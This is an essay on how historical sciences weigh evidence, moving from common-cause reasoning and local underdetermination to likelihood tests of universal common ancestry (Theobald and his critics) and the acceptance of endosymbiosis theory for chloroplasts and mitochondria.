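Suppose that a power cut darkens a whole street on 1% of evenings, and that on any other evening each house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of blowing a fuse. Two neighbouring houses will both be dark on about 1% of evenings, which is more than 80 times as often as if their failures were unrelated. But if a resident knows that there was no power cut, she learns nothing about her own fuse from seeing her neighbour's dark windows.

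The principle can suggest a common cause where there is none. In an example from Elliott Sober that Cleland discusses, British bread prices and Venetian sea levels have both been rising for two centuries. If, for simplicity, both rose every year, each was above its median in half of the years. Were the two independent in Reichenbach's sense, both would be above their medians in a quarter of the years. Instead, both were above their medians in half of the years, because each was above its median throughout the second hundred years. The correlation is as strong as it could be, but bread prices and sea levels need not have a common cause.

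Sober concludes that scientists should compare a particular hypothesis of common origin with a particular hypothesis of separate origins, and favour neither in advance. Matching traces then support a common origin only if the match would be less probable with separate origins, which depends on what the separate causes would have done. Bats and birds, for example, both have wings but did not inherit them from a winged common ancestor. Natural selection can produce similar features separately in animals that live in similar ways, so wings are weaker evidence of common ancestry than a shared feature that is useless to both animals.

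Cleland defends the principle that most seemingly improbable coincidences have a common cause, which is weaker than Reichenbach's. She replies that it is not improbable for two quantities both to rise for a time. If bread prices and sea levels had risen in exactly the same proportion, scientists would look for a common cause, such as a warming climate that melted glaciers and ruined harvests. She thinks scientists should start by presuming a common cause and drop that presumption if they find evidence against it. For example, researchers studying the extinctions at the end of the Permian period, about 250 million years ago, first looked for one cause of what seemed to be one long event. They considered separate causes only after better dating revealed two waves of extinction about 10 million years apart.

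Cleland's reply answers the bread example, but in giving it she concedes much of Sober's point. Calling a match improbable means that it would be improbable if the causes were separate, and nobody can judge this without some idea of how separate causes behave. Her presumption makes a difference mainly when scientists know little about how separate causes behave, which is also when their judgments of improbability are least reliable.

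### Traces that no longer exist

The philosopher Derek Turner argues in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) that Cleland's conclusion about the standing of historical science doesn't follow from Lewis's asymmetry. A past event may have had many effects, but if natural processes have since destroyed them, scientists may never be able to choose between two rival accounts of it. One of Turner's examples was the colour of dinosaurs, which he thought paleontologists would never discover. Philosophers call this problem local underdetermination, because it concerns particular hypotheses rather than science as a whole. *Stepping forwards by looking back* (Currie 2021) says that debate about how much historical science can achieve has centred on such cases.

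Cleland answers that Turner confuses degrading information with destroying it. The marks that dogs' teeth and stone tools leave on bones show why the distinction matters. Suppose an archaeologist identifies fresh marks correctly 90% of the time. Each mark then has a likelihood ratio of 9, and about three independent marks will typically give her a combined ratio of 100. Now suppose that wear has made nine marks in ten equally likely to look like either kind, and that she can't tell which nine. She will be right only 54% of the time, the ratio for each mark falls to about 1.17, and she will typically need about 360 marks. If wear has affected every mark in this way, the ratio is 1 and no number of marks will help her. (The figures are invented.)

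Better instruments can recover information that seemed lost. Geologists identified the Chicxulub crater, which lies under a kilometre of younger rock, from small differences in gravity. In 2008 researchers found preserved grains of pigment in a fossil feather from a Cretaceous bird, and by 2010 two teams had inferred the colour patterns of two small feathered dinosaurs.

Turner was wrong about the dinosaurs, which is a good reason to distrust predictions that something will never be known. But his logical point stands, and Cleland's own account of the asymmetry supports it. She says that Lewis's thesis requires only that traces exist, even if they are too small or too scattered for anyone to decode. The light that left the Earth during the Cretaceous may still carry information about dinosaurs, but no paleontologist can recover it. Cleland concludes that scientists can never rule out finding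 a smoking gun. Someone could accept this and still think that scientists will never find one for many past events.

### The role of prediction

Cleland also argues that predictions matter much less in historical science than in experiments. The Alvarezes did not predict the iridium, and she thinks nobody could have deduced it from the hypothesis of an impact, because some meteorites contain little iridium and erosion could have dispersed it. For similar reasons, she thinks a failed prediction seldom refutes a historical hypothesis. According to the "snowball Earth" hypothesis, ice covered the whole planet several times between about 850 and 555 million years ago. Some geologists expected that no sediment would have formed during a total freeze, but in 2002 a team working in Oman found layers of sediment from the period. Turner had cited this as a rare case in which a failed prediction refuted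 a historical hypothesis. Cleland replies that geologists continued to debate the hypothesis, because the prediction depended on climate models with many doubtful assumptions.

Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, objects that Cleland counts something as a prediction only if it follows logically from the hypothesis. He suggests a looser sense, based on the law of likelihood, in which a hypothesis predicts any finding that favours it over a rival. In this sense, the impact hypothesis predicts excess iridium even if many impacts leave none, and the pandemic hypothesis doesn't. But this definition is very loose, since it also covers facts that everyone knew before anyone thought of the hypothesis.

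Turner's better argument concerns Ward's ammonites. Ward first searched on the Spanish coast, where the last ammonites lay 10 metres below the clay, as if they had died out long before the impact. He then moved a short way up the coast to France and found them right up to the boundary. Cleland calls Ward's expectation a "vague prognostication" that such fossils probably existed somewhere on Earth. Turner answers that vague predictions can still count in a theory's favour, and that nobody could have tailored the impact hypothesis to fit fossils Ward had not yet found.

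Cleland had replied to earlier versions of this objection in 2011. She argued that the French ammonites would have been just as significant if Ward had found them by accident, and that predictions mainly tell scientists where to look. She seems to be right about the ammonites. A match to a vague prediction is usually weak evidence because someone who searches enough places may find one by luck. But ammonites could not have left fossils just below the clay in France if they had already died out everywhere, however many places Ward had searched first. Their absence in Spain was much weaker evidence, since a local crisis could explain it.

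Turner also points out that some historical research involves no smoking gun. Paleontologists have noticed, for example, that animals in the fossil record tend to be smaller just after a mass extinction than before it. No single fossil could establish this pattern, which researchers can see only by comparing very large numbers of specimens.

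## How strong the numerical case for common ancestry is

The word "evolution" covers several claims, and scientists can check some of them far more often than others:

- Populations change over the generations. Biologists can watch this happen in bacteria and insects as often as they like.
- Natural selection causes some of these changes. Researchers can test this repeatedly too, for example by counting which moths the birds eat.
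- The members of certain groups, such as mammals, share an ancestor. Each such ancestor lived only once, but there are many groups to compare.
- All known life shares an ancestor. This is a single claim about a single history.

Common ancestry is an important part of Darwin's theory in its own right, as Sober (2010) notes in *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin’s Origin*, although people often describe the theory as evolution by natural selection. Selection could operate just as well in fifty unrelated lineages as in one. Darwin was confident that animals descend from at most four or five ancestors, and plants from no more than that, but he was less sure that all life shares a single ancestor, which he inferred only "from analogy".

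Most of the classic evidence, such as fossils and the geographical distribution of species, concerns particular groups and doesn't show whether humans are related to bacteria. Sober and Steel (2002), in *Testing the Hypothesis of Common Ancestry*, point out that universal common ancestry is compatible with life having begun several times, provided that all the lines but one died out.

### One genetic code

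Cells build proteins by reading genetic instructions three letters at a time, and each triplet stands for a particular amino acid. In nearly every organism, UUU stands for phenylalanine. Francis Crick suggested in 1968 that this code is a "frozen accident". Many other codes would have worked, but once a lineage had one, any change would have damaged many proteins at once. Separate origins of life should therefore have led to different codes.

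Carl Woese had already objected to an earlier version of this argument, pointing out that if chemical attraction between triplets and amino acids determined the code, separate origins of life could have produced the same one. Few biologists accepted this at the time because evidence was lacking, but Michael Yarus and Rob Knight later found that some amino acids do tend to bind to RNA containing their own triplets. The code also isn't completely frozen, since a few organisms use slightly different versions. All this weakens Crick's argument, but nobody can say by how much without a model of how codes evolve.

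Sober and Steel add that other features of life look like frozen accidents. The amino acids in proteins are all left-handed, for example, although right-handed ones would apparently work just as well. How strongly such a match supports common ancestry depends on the number of workable alternatives. If two separate origins had each been equally likely to use left-handed or right-handed amino acids, they would have matched half the time, so the match favours common ancestry by only 2 to 1. A match between genetic codes would favour it by a million to one if there had been a million equally likely codes.

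There is also reason to expect a single surviving lineage before looking at any of these features. Darwin, and later the biochemist Alexander Oparin, suggested that existing life would consume the materials from which new life might form. Even if life began several times, chance extinctions would tend to leave the descendants of only one beginning, much as surnames die out in a small village. Sober and Steel object that nobody knows how many beginnings to expect, or whether enough time has passed for all but one lineage to disappear.

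### Five proteins and 11 species

In 1982 David Penny, Les Foulds and Michael Hendy tested common ancestry by comparing family trees built from different proteins. If a group of species shares one family tree, the trees built from each protein should be similar. If the species arose separately, there is no shared tree to recover, and the trees should differ. According to the biologist Rodrigo, the test used five biomolecules from 11 species.

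Eleven species can be connected in 34,459,425 different trees, even if the trees don't have to show where their root is. Three species can be connected in only one way. A fourth can join any of three branches, a fifth any of five, and so on up to the eleventh, which can join any of 17. Multiplying 3 × 5 × 7 × … × 17 gives the total. The five proteins could therefore have given very different trees, but the trees agreed closely.

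Sober and Steel found two weaknesses in this test. Proteins that evolved along one tree may give different trees if they changed according to different rules. Proteins from unrelated species may also give the same tree repeatedly. If two of four unrelated microbes live in hot springs, and heat favours the same amino acids in all their proteins, protein after protein will group those two together. This is hard to believe of mammals but a more serious worry for microbes. The biochemist Douglas Theobald told Scientific American that the 1982 study was "cool" but did not test universal ancestry.

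Testing the ancestry of all life is harder because traces fade. Sober and Steel derived a limit for a trait with two possible states that switches between them at a constant average rate of r times a year. Let X be the trait's state in the common ancestor of n species, t years ago, and let Y be its states in those species today. The mutual information I(X,Y), a measure of how much someone could learn about X from Y, satisfies

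I(X,Y) ≤ n e^(−4rt)

If 1,000 species share an ancestor that lived 20 million years ago, and a trait switches once every 2 million years, the limit is 1,000 × e^(−40), or about 4 × 10^(−15). Someone who knew the trait in all 1,000 species would still practically be guessing its state in the ancestor. The common ancestor of all life would have lived billions of years ago, so only features that change very slowly could still carry information about it.

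### Chance is only one rival

Some proteins change slowly, and biologists usually judge whether two proteins are related from their similarity. The standard search program, BLAST, reports an E-value, which is the number of equally good matches expected by chance. When the E-value is 10^(−50), chance is not a serious explanation for the match.

In *A formal test of the theory of universal common ancestry* (2010), Theobald argued that an E-value cannot be evidence for or against common ancestry, because the calculation concerns only random sequences. Two proteins may also be alike because selection favoured the same amino acids in both, because a working protein must have a certain shape, or because some mutations are more common than others. A large E-value doesn't show separate origins either, since related proteins may have changed so much that they no longer look alike.

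This claim is slightly too strong. A close match is much more probable if two proteins share an ancestor than if their sequences are random, so it does favour common ancestry over chance. But it may not favour common ancestry over convergence, in which unrelated proteins evolve to become similar.

### One tree or several

Theobald wanted to compare common ancestry with separate ancestry directly. He used 23 proteins found in all known life, taken from 12 species. Four were bacteria and four were archaea, single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but differ from them chemically. The other four were eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus: a human, a fruit fly, a roundworm and baker's yeast. Other biologists had already lined up the protein sequences, giving 6,591 positions, each with one amino acid per species.

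He represented universal common ancestry as one tree connecting all 12 species, and separate ancestry as two or more unconnected trees. A model of how amino acids replace one another gives the probability of the observed sequences on each tree. If there are several trees, the probability of all the sequences is the product of the probabilities for each tree.

As a simplified example, suppose that two proteins are made from 20 equally common amino acids. If the proteins have separate origins, any particular pair of amino acids at a position has a probability of 1/20 × 1/20, or 1/400. If they have a common ancestor, suppose there is a 50% chance that a position has stayed the same in both since they split, and that otherwise the two amino acids are effectively random. A particular matching pair then has a probability of 1/20 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/20), or 10.5/400, and a particular mismatched pair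 has a probability of 0.5/400. Each match therefore multiplies the odds on common ancestry by 10.5, and each mismatch halves them. If 40 positions out of 100 match, the odds rise by a factor of about 10^23. If only five match, the number expected by chance, the odds fall by a similar factor.

Theobald's models were more realistic, and they contained adjustable quantities, or parameters. Since a model with more parameters can fit data better even if it is wrong, he compared the hypotheses in three ways:

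- The log-likelihood ratio measures only fit. It is the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities that two models give the data, with each model's parameters set to their best values.
- The Akaike information criterion (AIC) penalizes extra parameters. Theobald calculated it as L − K, where L is the log-likelihood and K is the number of parameters. (Many statisticians multiply this by −2, so that lower scores are better.)
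- The log Bayes factor uses the average probability of the data over all parameter values, weighted by a prior, instead of the probability at the best values.

The table shows how much worse each form of separate ancestry scored than a single tree. By convention, a difference of 5 already counts as very strong evidence.

| Separate ancestry for | Log-likelihood | AIC | Log Bayes factor | AIC, allowing gene transfer |
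|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | 6,569 | 6,586 | 6,889 | 8,033 |
| Eukaryotes | 7,805 | 7,822 | 8,031 | 8,864 |
| Archaea | 8,192 | 8,210 | 8,488 | 9,243 |
| All three groups | 13,350 | 13,384 | 13,865 | 15,263 |
| Humans alone | 14,040 | 14,057 | 14,001 | 14,532 |

The closest rival puts bacteria on a separate tree. Its two trees have 18 branches in total, compared with 21 for the single tree, so it has three fewer parameters for branches. But the bacterial tree adds 19 parameters for the frequencies of its amino acids and one for how much the rate of change varies between positions. The rival therefore has 17 more parameters, and adding 17 to 6,569 gives the AIC difference of 6,586.

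These scores are natural logarithms. Dividing 6,586 by ln 10 (about 2.3026) converts it to a base-10 logarithm of about 2,860. If both hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, universal common ancestry is about 10^2,860 times as probable as its closest rival.

A log-likelihood difference of 6,569 over 6,591 positions is about 1 per position, so an average position favours common ancestry by about 2.7 to 1. The total is enormous because the models treat thousands of positions as independent pieces of evidence.

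Theobald also checked whether his method could favour separate ancestry. He randomly shuffled the positions in one group's sequences, which kept the same amino acids but destroyed their correspondence with the other groups. Separate trees then scored higher by about a thousand log-likelihood units.

Another difficulty was that microbes can pass genes to organisms that are not their offspring, so proteins in one cell may have different histories. Biologists suspected that this had happened with nine of the 23 proteins. Theobald therefore tried models in which every protein has its own tree. These models also allow for mergers between a bacterium and an archaeon, which some biologists think produced the first eukaryotes. When both assumed common ancestry, the new models scored 2,633 better on the AIC than the old ones. Common ancestry still scored much better than the alternatives, as the last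 column of the table shows.

The success of these models fits poorly with the idea behind the 1982 test, that different proteins should give similar trees. In *Infinitely long branches and an informal test of common ancestry*, Martins and Posada (2016) criticize Theobald for not measuring how much his 23 trees disagreed. Measuring this could have shown that separate proteins support similar histories, which would have been a powerful argument in itself.

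### Similar sequences with no ancestor

In *The common ancestry of life*, published later in 2010, Koonin and Wolf called Theobald's result "a trivial consequence of significant sequence similarity". They believe in universal common ancestry but denied that he had tested it.

To show this, they constructed artificial proteins. They recorded how often each amino acid occurred at each of 5,242 positions in real proteins, then chose 200 of these positions at random. They generated 20 sequences by drawing each amino acid independently, according to the recorded frequencies. If a position is nearly always glycine in real proteins, it will be glycine in nearly all 20 artificial ones. The sequences are therefore very similar, although they did not evolve from an ancestor and no two are more closely related than any other two.

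Koonin and Wolf made 100 such sets and divided each into two halves of ten sequences. A single tree for all 20 sequences fit better than two separate trees in every set, by an average of 506 log-likelihood units. Over all 100 sets, the odds in favour of one tree came to about 10^21,993, far more than Theobald had found for real organisms. When they instead joined halves from different sets, which did not resemble each other, separate trees fit better every time.

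Theobald's shuffled data could not have revealed this problem. Martins and Posada point out that shuffling makes the sequences dissimilar, so the test may have favoured separate ancestry for that reason alone.

Theobald replied in 2011 that the similarities among real proteins are nested, with small groups of close relatives inside larger groups of more distant ones, and that Koonin and Wolf's artificial proteins lacked this structure. To see how much this mattered, he fitted "star trees", in which every lineage starts from the same point and none form smaller groups. A star tree fitted the artificial proteins better than separate trees did, but it fitted the real proteins worse than separate trees by more than 20,000 log-likelihood units. He concluded that his result came mainly from nested structure rather than from similarity alone.

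The comparison shows that the real proteins have a nested structure. But separate trees for bacteria, archaea and eukaryotes can explain the nesting within each group, just as a single tree can, without explaining why the three groups resemble one another. This resemblance therefore probably accounts for most of the single tree's lead, and Koonin and Wolf seem to be right about that.

Theobald also argued that Koonin and Wolf had simulated common ancestry without realizing it, since a star tree has an ancestor at its centre. Martins and Posada reply with a simple model of how a position changes. If the ancestor had amino acid a, the probability that a descendant has amino acid b at the end of a branch of length t is

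P(b | a, t) = e^(−t) × δ + (1 − e^(−t)) × π_b

where δ is 1 if a and b are the same and 0 otherwise, and π_b is the general frequency of b. In Koonin and Wolf's simulation, the probability of b is just π_b, whatever any ancestor had. The formula gives this result only if e^(−t) is zero, which requires an infinitely long branch. An ancestor at the other end of such a branch would have no influence on its descendants. Theobald's own models of separate ancestry are mathematically equivalent to trees with a branch of this kind, so he can't count it as common ancestry here.

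Martins and Posada then ran a simpler version, with eight unrelated sequences of 1,000 positions drawn from one pool of amino acids. The correct model of amino acid change was among the candidates, but the test still selected a single tree in more than 97% of the runs.

### Lining up the proteins

Yonezawa and Hasegawa (2012), in *Some Problems in Proving the Existence of the Universal Common Ancestor*, describe a test on two real mitochondrial genes that appear to be unrelated, *cytb* and *nd2*, from a cow, a deer and a hippopotamus. When they first published the example in 2010, Theobald's method favoured a common origin for the two genes. Theobald objected that they had compared DNA letters, and that the genetic code can make unrelated genes look alike. When they compared amino acids instead, the most detailed model of mitochondrial proteins favoured separate origins, but some simpler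 models still favoured a common one.

The result also depended on how the sequences were aligned. Proteins gain and lose amino acids as they evolve, so biologists insert gaps to line up corresponding positions. These gaps can create matches by accident. The sequences CATGAC and ATGCCA do not match at any position, but if the second is shifted one place to the right, four of the five overlapping positions match.

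With no gaps in the alignment, Yonezawa and Hasegawa's detailed model favoured separate origins by 12 units on Theobald's scale. With the alignment program's usual settings, the margin fell to 0.3 units. With settings that allowed gaps more freely, the model favoured a common origin by about 40 units.

In *Testing for Universal Common Ancestry*, Martins and Posada (2014) measured how serious this problem could be. They simulated 200 sets of proteins, each with four bacterial and four eukaryotic sequences that had evolved on unconnected trees. Theobald's test correctly favoured separate ancestry in all 200 sets when the sequences were unaligned. After a program aligned them, producing alignments that were 7% to 11% gaps, the test wrongly favoured common ancestry in all 200, so under those conditions it was not a severe test of common ancestry.

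The mistake was to use the same alignment for both hypotheses, when the program had made it by searching for matches. A better method treats the alignment as unknown and calculates the probability of the original sequences under each hypothesis. Martins and Posada tried this on 100 simulated sets of unrelated proteins. The method correctly favoured separate ancestry in 86 sets, favoured common ancestry in 12 and was inconclusive in two. It took more than a week for each set of eight short proteins.

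Theobald's 23 proteins were less vulnerable to this bias than the simulated ones, because they are similar enough to align well and the biologists who compiled them had removed the doubtful regions. Theobald also repeated his gene-transfer comparison with the slower method and got nearly the same result. These points answer the objection about alignment well, at least for his data, and Martins and Posada say they don't deny that these proteins share an ancestor.

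Biologists had chosen the proteins for their similarity, which made them easy to line up. Martins and Posada argue that this choice excludes the proteins most likely to count against common ancestry. In their 2016 simulations, they selected the most similar positions from unrelated sequences, and the test favored a single tree whenever more than 44% of the amino acids matched on average.

Theobald argued in his original paper that leaving out proteins found in only one group makes no difference, because animals, for example, would be just as likely to evolve a new protein whether or not they were related to bacteria. This seems right for proteins that are really new. It is less convincing for proteins that do the same job in different groups but look nothing alike, because we would expect many of those if the groups had separate origins. Yet anyone studying such an old ancestor has to rely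 on slowly changing proteins, so the selection is hard to avoid.

### What the odds leave out

The figure of 10^2,860 compares one model with the best rival Theobald considered. Its calculation depends on assumptions, including that positions change independently and that the same rules of change apply throughout a tree. The choice of score also makes a large difference. The log Bayes factor of 6,889 corresponds to odds of about 10^2,992, which is more than 10^131 times as high. Theobald estimated that factor by a method that Martins and Posada describe as numerically unstable.

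More importantly, none of the rival hypotheses Theobald tested allowed unrelated proteins to converge. As with the laboratories that shared a reference sample, if there is even one chance in a million that some unknown constraint would make all these proteins similar without common ancestry, the likelihood ratio can't be more than about a million. Martins and Posada conclude that nobody should trust Theobald's test unless there are already good reasons to rule out convergence.

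Koonin and Wolf think many different protein sequences can do the same job. Experiments suggest that proteins can evolve along many different paths, even though most possible sequences don't work. In the few known cases where similar protein sequences evolved separately, only a handful of important amino acids converged. For about 10% of known enzyme functions, biologists have found proteins that do the same job with no detectable similarity in sequence or structure. Koonin and Wolf call it "a virtual impossibility" that more than 100 universal proteins all converged.

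This is a stronger argument for common ancestry than Theobald's exponent, because it deals with the rival hypothesis his models omitted. It also relies on facts that biologists can check in one protein after another. It doesn't supply precise odds, since nobody knows how often whole proteins converge or how much convergence in one would raise the chance of convergence in others. But someone who thinks separate origins are likely would need to explain why over 100 proteins converged when the known cases are so limited, and why the genetic codes match.

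In 2013 Penny, White and Zhong proposed a test that addresses convergence more directly. It compares the reconstructed ancestral sequences of two groups, which should be more alike than those of living species if the groups share an ancestor, and less alike if unrelated proteins have converged. Martins and Posada think this test avoids the main faults of Theobald's because it also takes the alignment into account.

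## How endosymbiosis came to be accepted

Biologists testing whether all life shares a common ancestor struggled to say what evidence they should expect if it doesn't. The alternative was clearer for mitochondria and chloroplasts. These organelles (specialized structures inside a cell) either descend from bacteria that once lived on their own or developed inside the cell from its own genes and membranes. The bacterial account explained a good deal from the start, but most biologists ignored or resisted it until the 1970s, when they found evidence on which the two accounts made different predictions.

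### Two early versions

In 1905 the Russian botanist Konstantin Mereschkowsky argued that chloroplasts descend from cyanobacteria, photosynthetic bacteria then called blue-green algae. He took a hint from a short 1883 note by Andreas Schimper, according to *Are Cyanobacteria an Ancestor of Chloroplasts or Just One of the Gene Donors for Plants and Algae?* (2021), and started from the fact that chloroplasts reproduce by dividing. He did not think mitochondria had a similar origin. Mereschkowsky thought the nucleus came from another symbiosis, as Martin (2017) recounts in *Physiology, anaerobes, and the origin of mitosing cells 50 years on*.

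The American anatomist Ivan Wallin took nearly the opposite view in the 1920s. He argued that mitochondria descend from bacteria, citing their similar size, shape and staining, but he thought chloroplasts were altered mitochondria. So two people who argued from resemblance had reached incompatible conclusions, and nobody had a way to tell which was right. The cell biologist E. B. Wilson wrote in 1925 that many would find Wallin's ideas "too fantastic for present mention in polite biological society", though he allowed that they might one day deserve more serious consideration.

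### What Sagan's theory explained

Lynn Sagan, later known as Lynn Margulis, revived the idea in 1967, reportedly after more than a dozen journals had rejected her article. *On the Origin of Mitosing Cells* (Sagan, 1967) proposed that mitochondria, plastids (chloroplasts and their relatives) and flagella (the whip-like tails with which many cells swim) each descend from a different kind of bacterium. Martin credits her with the first thorough theory in which mitochondria and plastids come from different bacteria.

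Biologists had recently found DNA in both mitochondria and chloroplasts. They also had evidence that a cell can't build either organelle from scratch. For example, a few minutes of ultraviolet light can make the single-celled alga *Euglena* lose its chloroplasts permanently. Both findings make sense if the organelles were once independent cells.

Sagan's theory also resolved a disagreement about classification. Botanists grouped algae mainly by their pigments, and zoologists grouped single-celled organisms by the structure of the cell. The two methods often gave conflicting results, because very different cells can contain the same kind of plastid and very similar cells can contain different kinds. Sagan suggested that the cells and their plastids have separate family trees, as the fungus and the alga in a lichen do.

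She could also point to living examples of the process. The single-celled organism *Paramecium bursaria* keeps green algae inside it, and a cell that has lost its algae will take up new ones if someone feeds them to it.

Sagan's story about oxygen probably attracted most readers. In it, cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, other bacteria evolved to use it, and a cell that couldn't tolerate oxygen survived by taking in one of these bacteria. Martin thinks this link between cells and the history of the Earth helps explain why so many people embraced the theory. Later evidence has weakened the story. Biologists have found mitochondria in many organisms that live without oxygen, and geologists now think the oceans contained little oxygen until about 580 million years ago, roughly a billion years after the first eukaryotes appeared.

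### A rival that explained the same facts

Rudolf Raff and Henry Mahler argued in 1972 that mitochondria had a non-symbiotic origin. In 1974, Thomas Uzzell and Christina Spolsky rejected endosymbiosis for both mitochondria and chloroplasts, and asked in the title of their article whether the theory was "a revival of Special Creation". Lawrence Bogorad offered another account without symbiosis in 1975.

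Rival accounts held that organelles formed when some of the cell's own genes became enclosed in its membranes. Such an organelle would also contain DNA and reproduce by dividing, and a cell that lost it would be unable to make another. It might even resemble a bacterium. For example, the antibiotic chloramphenicol blocks protein production in bacteria and mitochondria but not in the rest of the cell. Endosymbiosis explains this easily, but if all complex cells evolved from bacteria, mitochondria might have kept the bacterial machinery while the rest of the cell changed.

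Many biologists already believed in a suitable ancestor for eukaryotes. In *The Philosophical Approach*, an interview with Gitschier (2015), the biochemist Ford Doolittle recalls that the dominant theory around 1970 was that bacteria gradually evolved into blue-green algae, then into more complex algae, and then into all other eukaryotes.

Sagan objected that nobody had found any intermediates between blue-green algae and other algae, alive or as fossils. This was some evidence against the gradual theory, but the intermediates could have died out without leaving fossils. She also argued that the same complicated form of photosynthesis was very unlikely to have evolved twice. That is true, but on the gradual theory it evolved only once and the other algae inherited it.

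Her own theory needed the further assumption that many genes had moved from the organelles to the nucleus, because the nucleus contains the genes for most of the proteins in mitochondria and chloroplasts. Sato exaggerates slightly in *Complex origins of chloroplast membranes with photosynthetic machineries* by writing that nobody at the time considered that genes could pass from a bacterium to a eukaryote. Wallin had suggested in 1925 that a symbiotic bacterium might add genes to its host's chromosomes, though he had no example to offer.

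A critic in 1970 could therefore admit that endosymbiosis was the more attractive explanation, and still reasonably decline to infer that it was true.

### Whose relatives are the organelle's genes?

The two accounts of where chloroplasts came from imply different ancestries for their genes. Some genes have copies in the nucleus, in the chloroplast and in free-living bacteria. If chloroplasts developed inside the cell, the nuclear and chloroplast copies of such a gene separated only after the cell's ancestors had split from those of today's bacteria, so these two copies should be each other's closest relatives. If the chloroplast is a captured cyanobacterium, its copy was distinct from the host's long before the capture, so its closest relatives should be the copies in living cyanobacteria, even though it has shared a cell with the nucleus for a billion years or more.

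The genes for ribosomal RNA suit this test well. This RNA is part of the ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, and chloroplasts and mitochondria have their own ribosomes. Doolittle, who worked in Halifax, Nova Scotia, realized he could carry out the test when Linda Bonen moved there. As a technician for the microbiologist Carl Woese, she had helped him develop a method for comparing ribosomal RNA.

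Researchers using this method grew cells with radioactive phosphorus, extracted the RNA, and cut it with an enzyme wherever the letter G occurred. They then separated the fragments, which ranged from a few letters to about 15, and worked out the sequence of each. Compiling the list of sequences, called a catalogue, took about three months for a single organism. Two unrelated RNAs will share many of the shortest fragments by chance but few of the long ones, so a large overlap among the long fragments suggests a close relationship.

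In *On the prokaryotic nature of red algal chloroplasts*, Bonen and Doolittle (1975) catalogued the RNA in the chloroplasts of the red alga *Porphyridium* and the RNA in the surrounding cell. They compared both catalogues with those of a cyanobacterium and two other bacteria. The chloroplast RNA was more like the bacterial RNA than like the RNA from the surrounding cell. Zablen and colleagues, in Woese's group, made a similar comparison at about the same time.

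In 1978 Robert Schwartz and Margaret Dayhoff published family trees based on proteins and RNA in which chloroplasts grouped with cyanobacteria and mitochondria with bacteria that use oxygen. Differences in the speed of genetic change can't easily explain these groupings. If chloroplast genes had changed more slowly than nuclear genes, the chloroplast's copy of a gene would look more bacterial even if the two copies were close relatives, as defenders of internal origin could argue. But it should then resemble bacteria in general, or whichever group the whole cell came from, and one ancestral cell can't have belonged to both of the groups in the trees.

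The result for mitochondria also agreed with an earlier argument based on a different kind of evidence. In 1975 Philip John and Bob Whatley compared how bacteria and mitochondria obtain energy, and concluded that the ancestor of mitochondria was probably related to the bacterium *Paracoccus denitrificans*. Biologists now place this species among the alphaproteobacteria, the group in which they also place the ancestor of mitochondria.

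Sagan wrote that free-living relatives of the organelles might still carry matching genes, and she put similarity of DNA first in a list of criteria for judging how closely microbes are related. The catalogues could therefore have counted against her theory. Martin points out that she had not foreseen that biologists would soon be building family trees from molecules, but he also notes that the competing theories had not predicted what the catalogues showed.

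### Why chloroplasts came first

*Symbionticism revisited*, a 1979 review named after Wallin's term, called the case for the symbiotic origin of chloroplasts "very strong" on the basis of the RNA catalogues. It described the origin of mitochondria as "more obscure", though a recent catalogue from wheat embryos suggested that they too came from symbiosis. Gray and Doolittle's 42-page review, *Has the endosymbiont hypothesis been proven?* (1982), then examined the evidence for both organelles. Sato credits this review and Schwartz and Dayhoff's trees with providing evidence for the cyanobacterial origin of chloroplasts, though he calls that evidence only qualitative.

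Michael Gray looked back on the debate in *Lynn Margulis and the endosymbiont hypothesis* (Gray 2017) and gave several reasons why the case for chloroplasts was always easier to make:

- Chloroplasts are younger, so they have usually had less time to change and are still much more like their bacterial relatives.
- They generally have more genes left to compare.
- Their machinery for making proteins has stayed more bacterial.

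Mitochondrial genes, by contrast, vary widely from one group of organisms to another. Mahler argued in 1981 that this made the mitochondrial system "unique", distinct from both bacteria and the rest of the cell. Biologists later found that the jakobids, a little-known group of single-celled organisms, have mitochondria with many more genes than those of animals or yeast, and that their mitochondrial DNA looks like a shrunken bacterial genome. This made it easier to understand the peculiarities of other mitochondria as later changes. Mahler's objection might have lasted much longer if biologists had studied only the mitochondria of animals and yeast.

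### The comparison in numbers

Suppose a critic in 1967 gives endosymbiosis odds of 1:20 for each organelle. The table shows how probable she might consider each finding if the organelle came from a bacterium, and if it developed inside the cell. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Finding | If from a bacterium | If from inside the cell | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organelle has its own DNA and reproduces by dividing | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2 |
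| Chloroplast genes group with cyanobacteria | 0.80 | 0.01 | 80 |
| Mitochondrial genes group with oxygen-using bacteria | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 |

The first finding raises her odds only to 1:10, a probability of about 9%, so she can agree that endosymbiosis explains the finding better and still think the theory is probably wrong. The gene comparison then raises her odds for chloroplasts to 8:1, or 89%. Mitochondrial genes had changed so much that a tree built from them was less reliable, so the likelihood ratio for mitochondria is lower. Her odds for them reach only 1:1, and she would be right to wait for more evidence, such as that from the jakobids.

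The important figure is 0.01, the chance that chloroplast genes would group with cyanobacteria because of some error, such as a misleading difference in rates of evolution. If the critic puts that chance at 0.10, the ratio falls to 8 and her odds for chloroplasts reach only 8:10, a probability of 44%. It therefore mattered that protein and ribosomal RNA comparisons agreed, because an error that affects one kind of molecule need not affect the other.

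Someone who found Sagan's explanation compelling enough to start at odds of 1:1 would have been at 2:1 before the gene comparison and 160:1 after it. Explanatory appeal might justify the two people's different starting odds, but the gene comparison led both of them to think endosymbiosis was probably true of chloroplasts.

### The third symbiont

Sagan's claim about flagella shows that a hypothesis can have great explanatory appeal without such evidence. She suggested that flagella descend from swimming bacteria, perhaps similar to the thin, corkscrew-shaped spirochaetes. She thought that a cell that swallowed such bacteria and kept them gained the ability to chase its food, and that their genes later gave rise to the structures that pull chromosomes apart when a cell divides. She worked out a series of steps by which this could have happened, each of which gave the cell an advantage.

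This hypothesis explained more than the one about chloroplasts did, since it covered both how cells swim and how they divide. It also took up far more of her article, in which Martin counts 14 pages with drawings of dividing cells and half a page on the origin of plastids.

Sagan wrote that her theory implied that every eukaryote must contain at least three kinds of DNA, in the nucleus, in the mitochondria and in the flagella or related structures. In 1989 researchers reported DNA in basal bodies, the structures at the base of flagella, but others could not reproduce the result. Gray says that efforts to find a genome there have failed.

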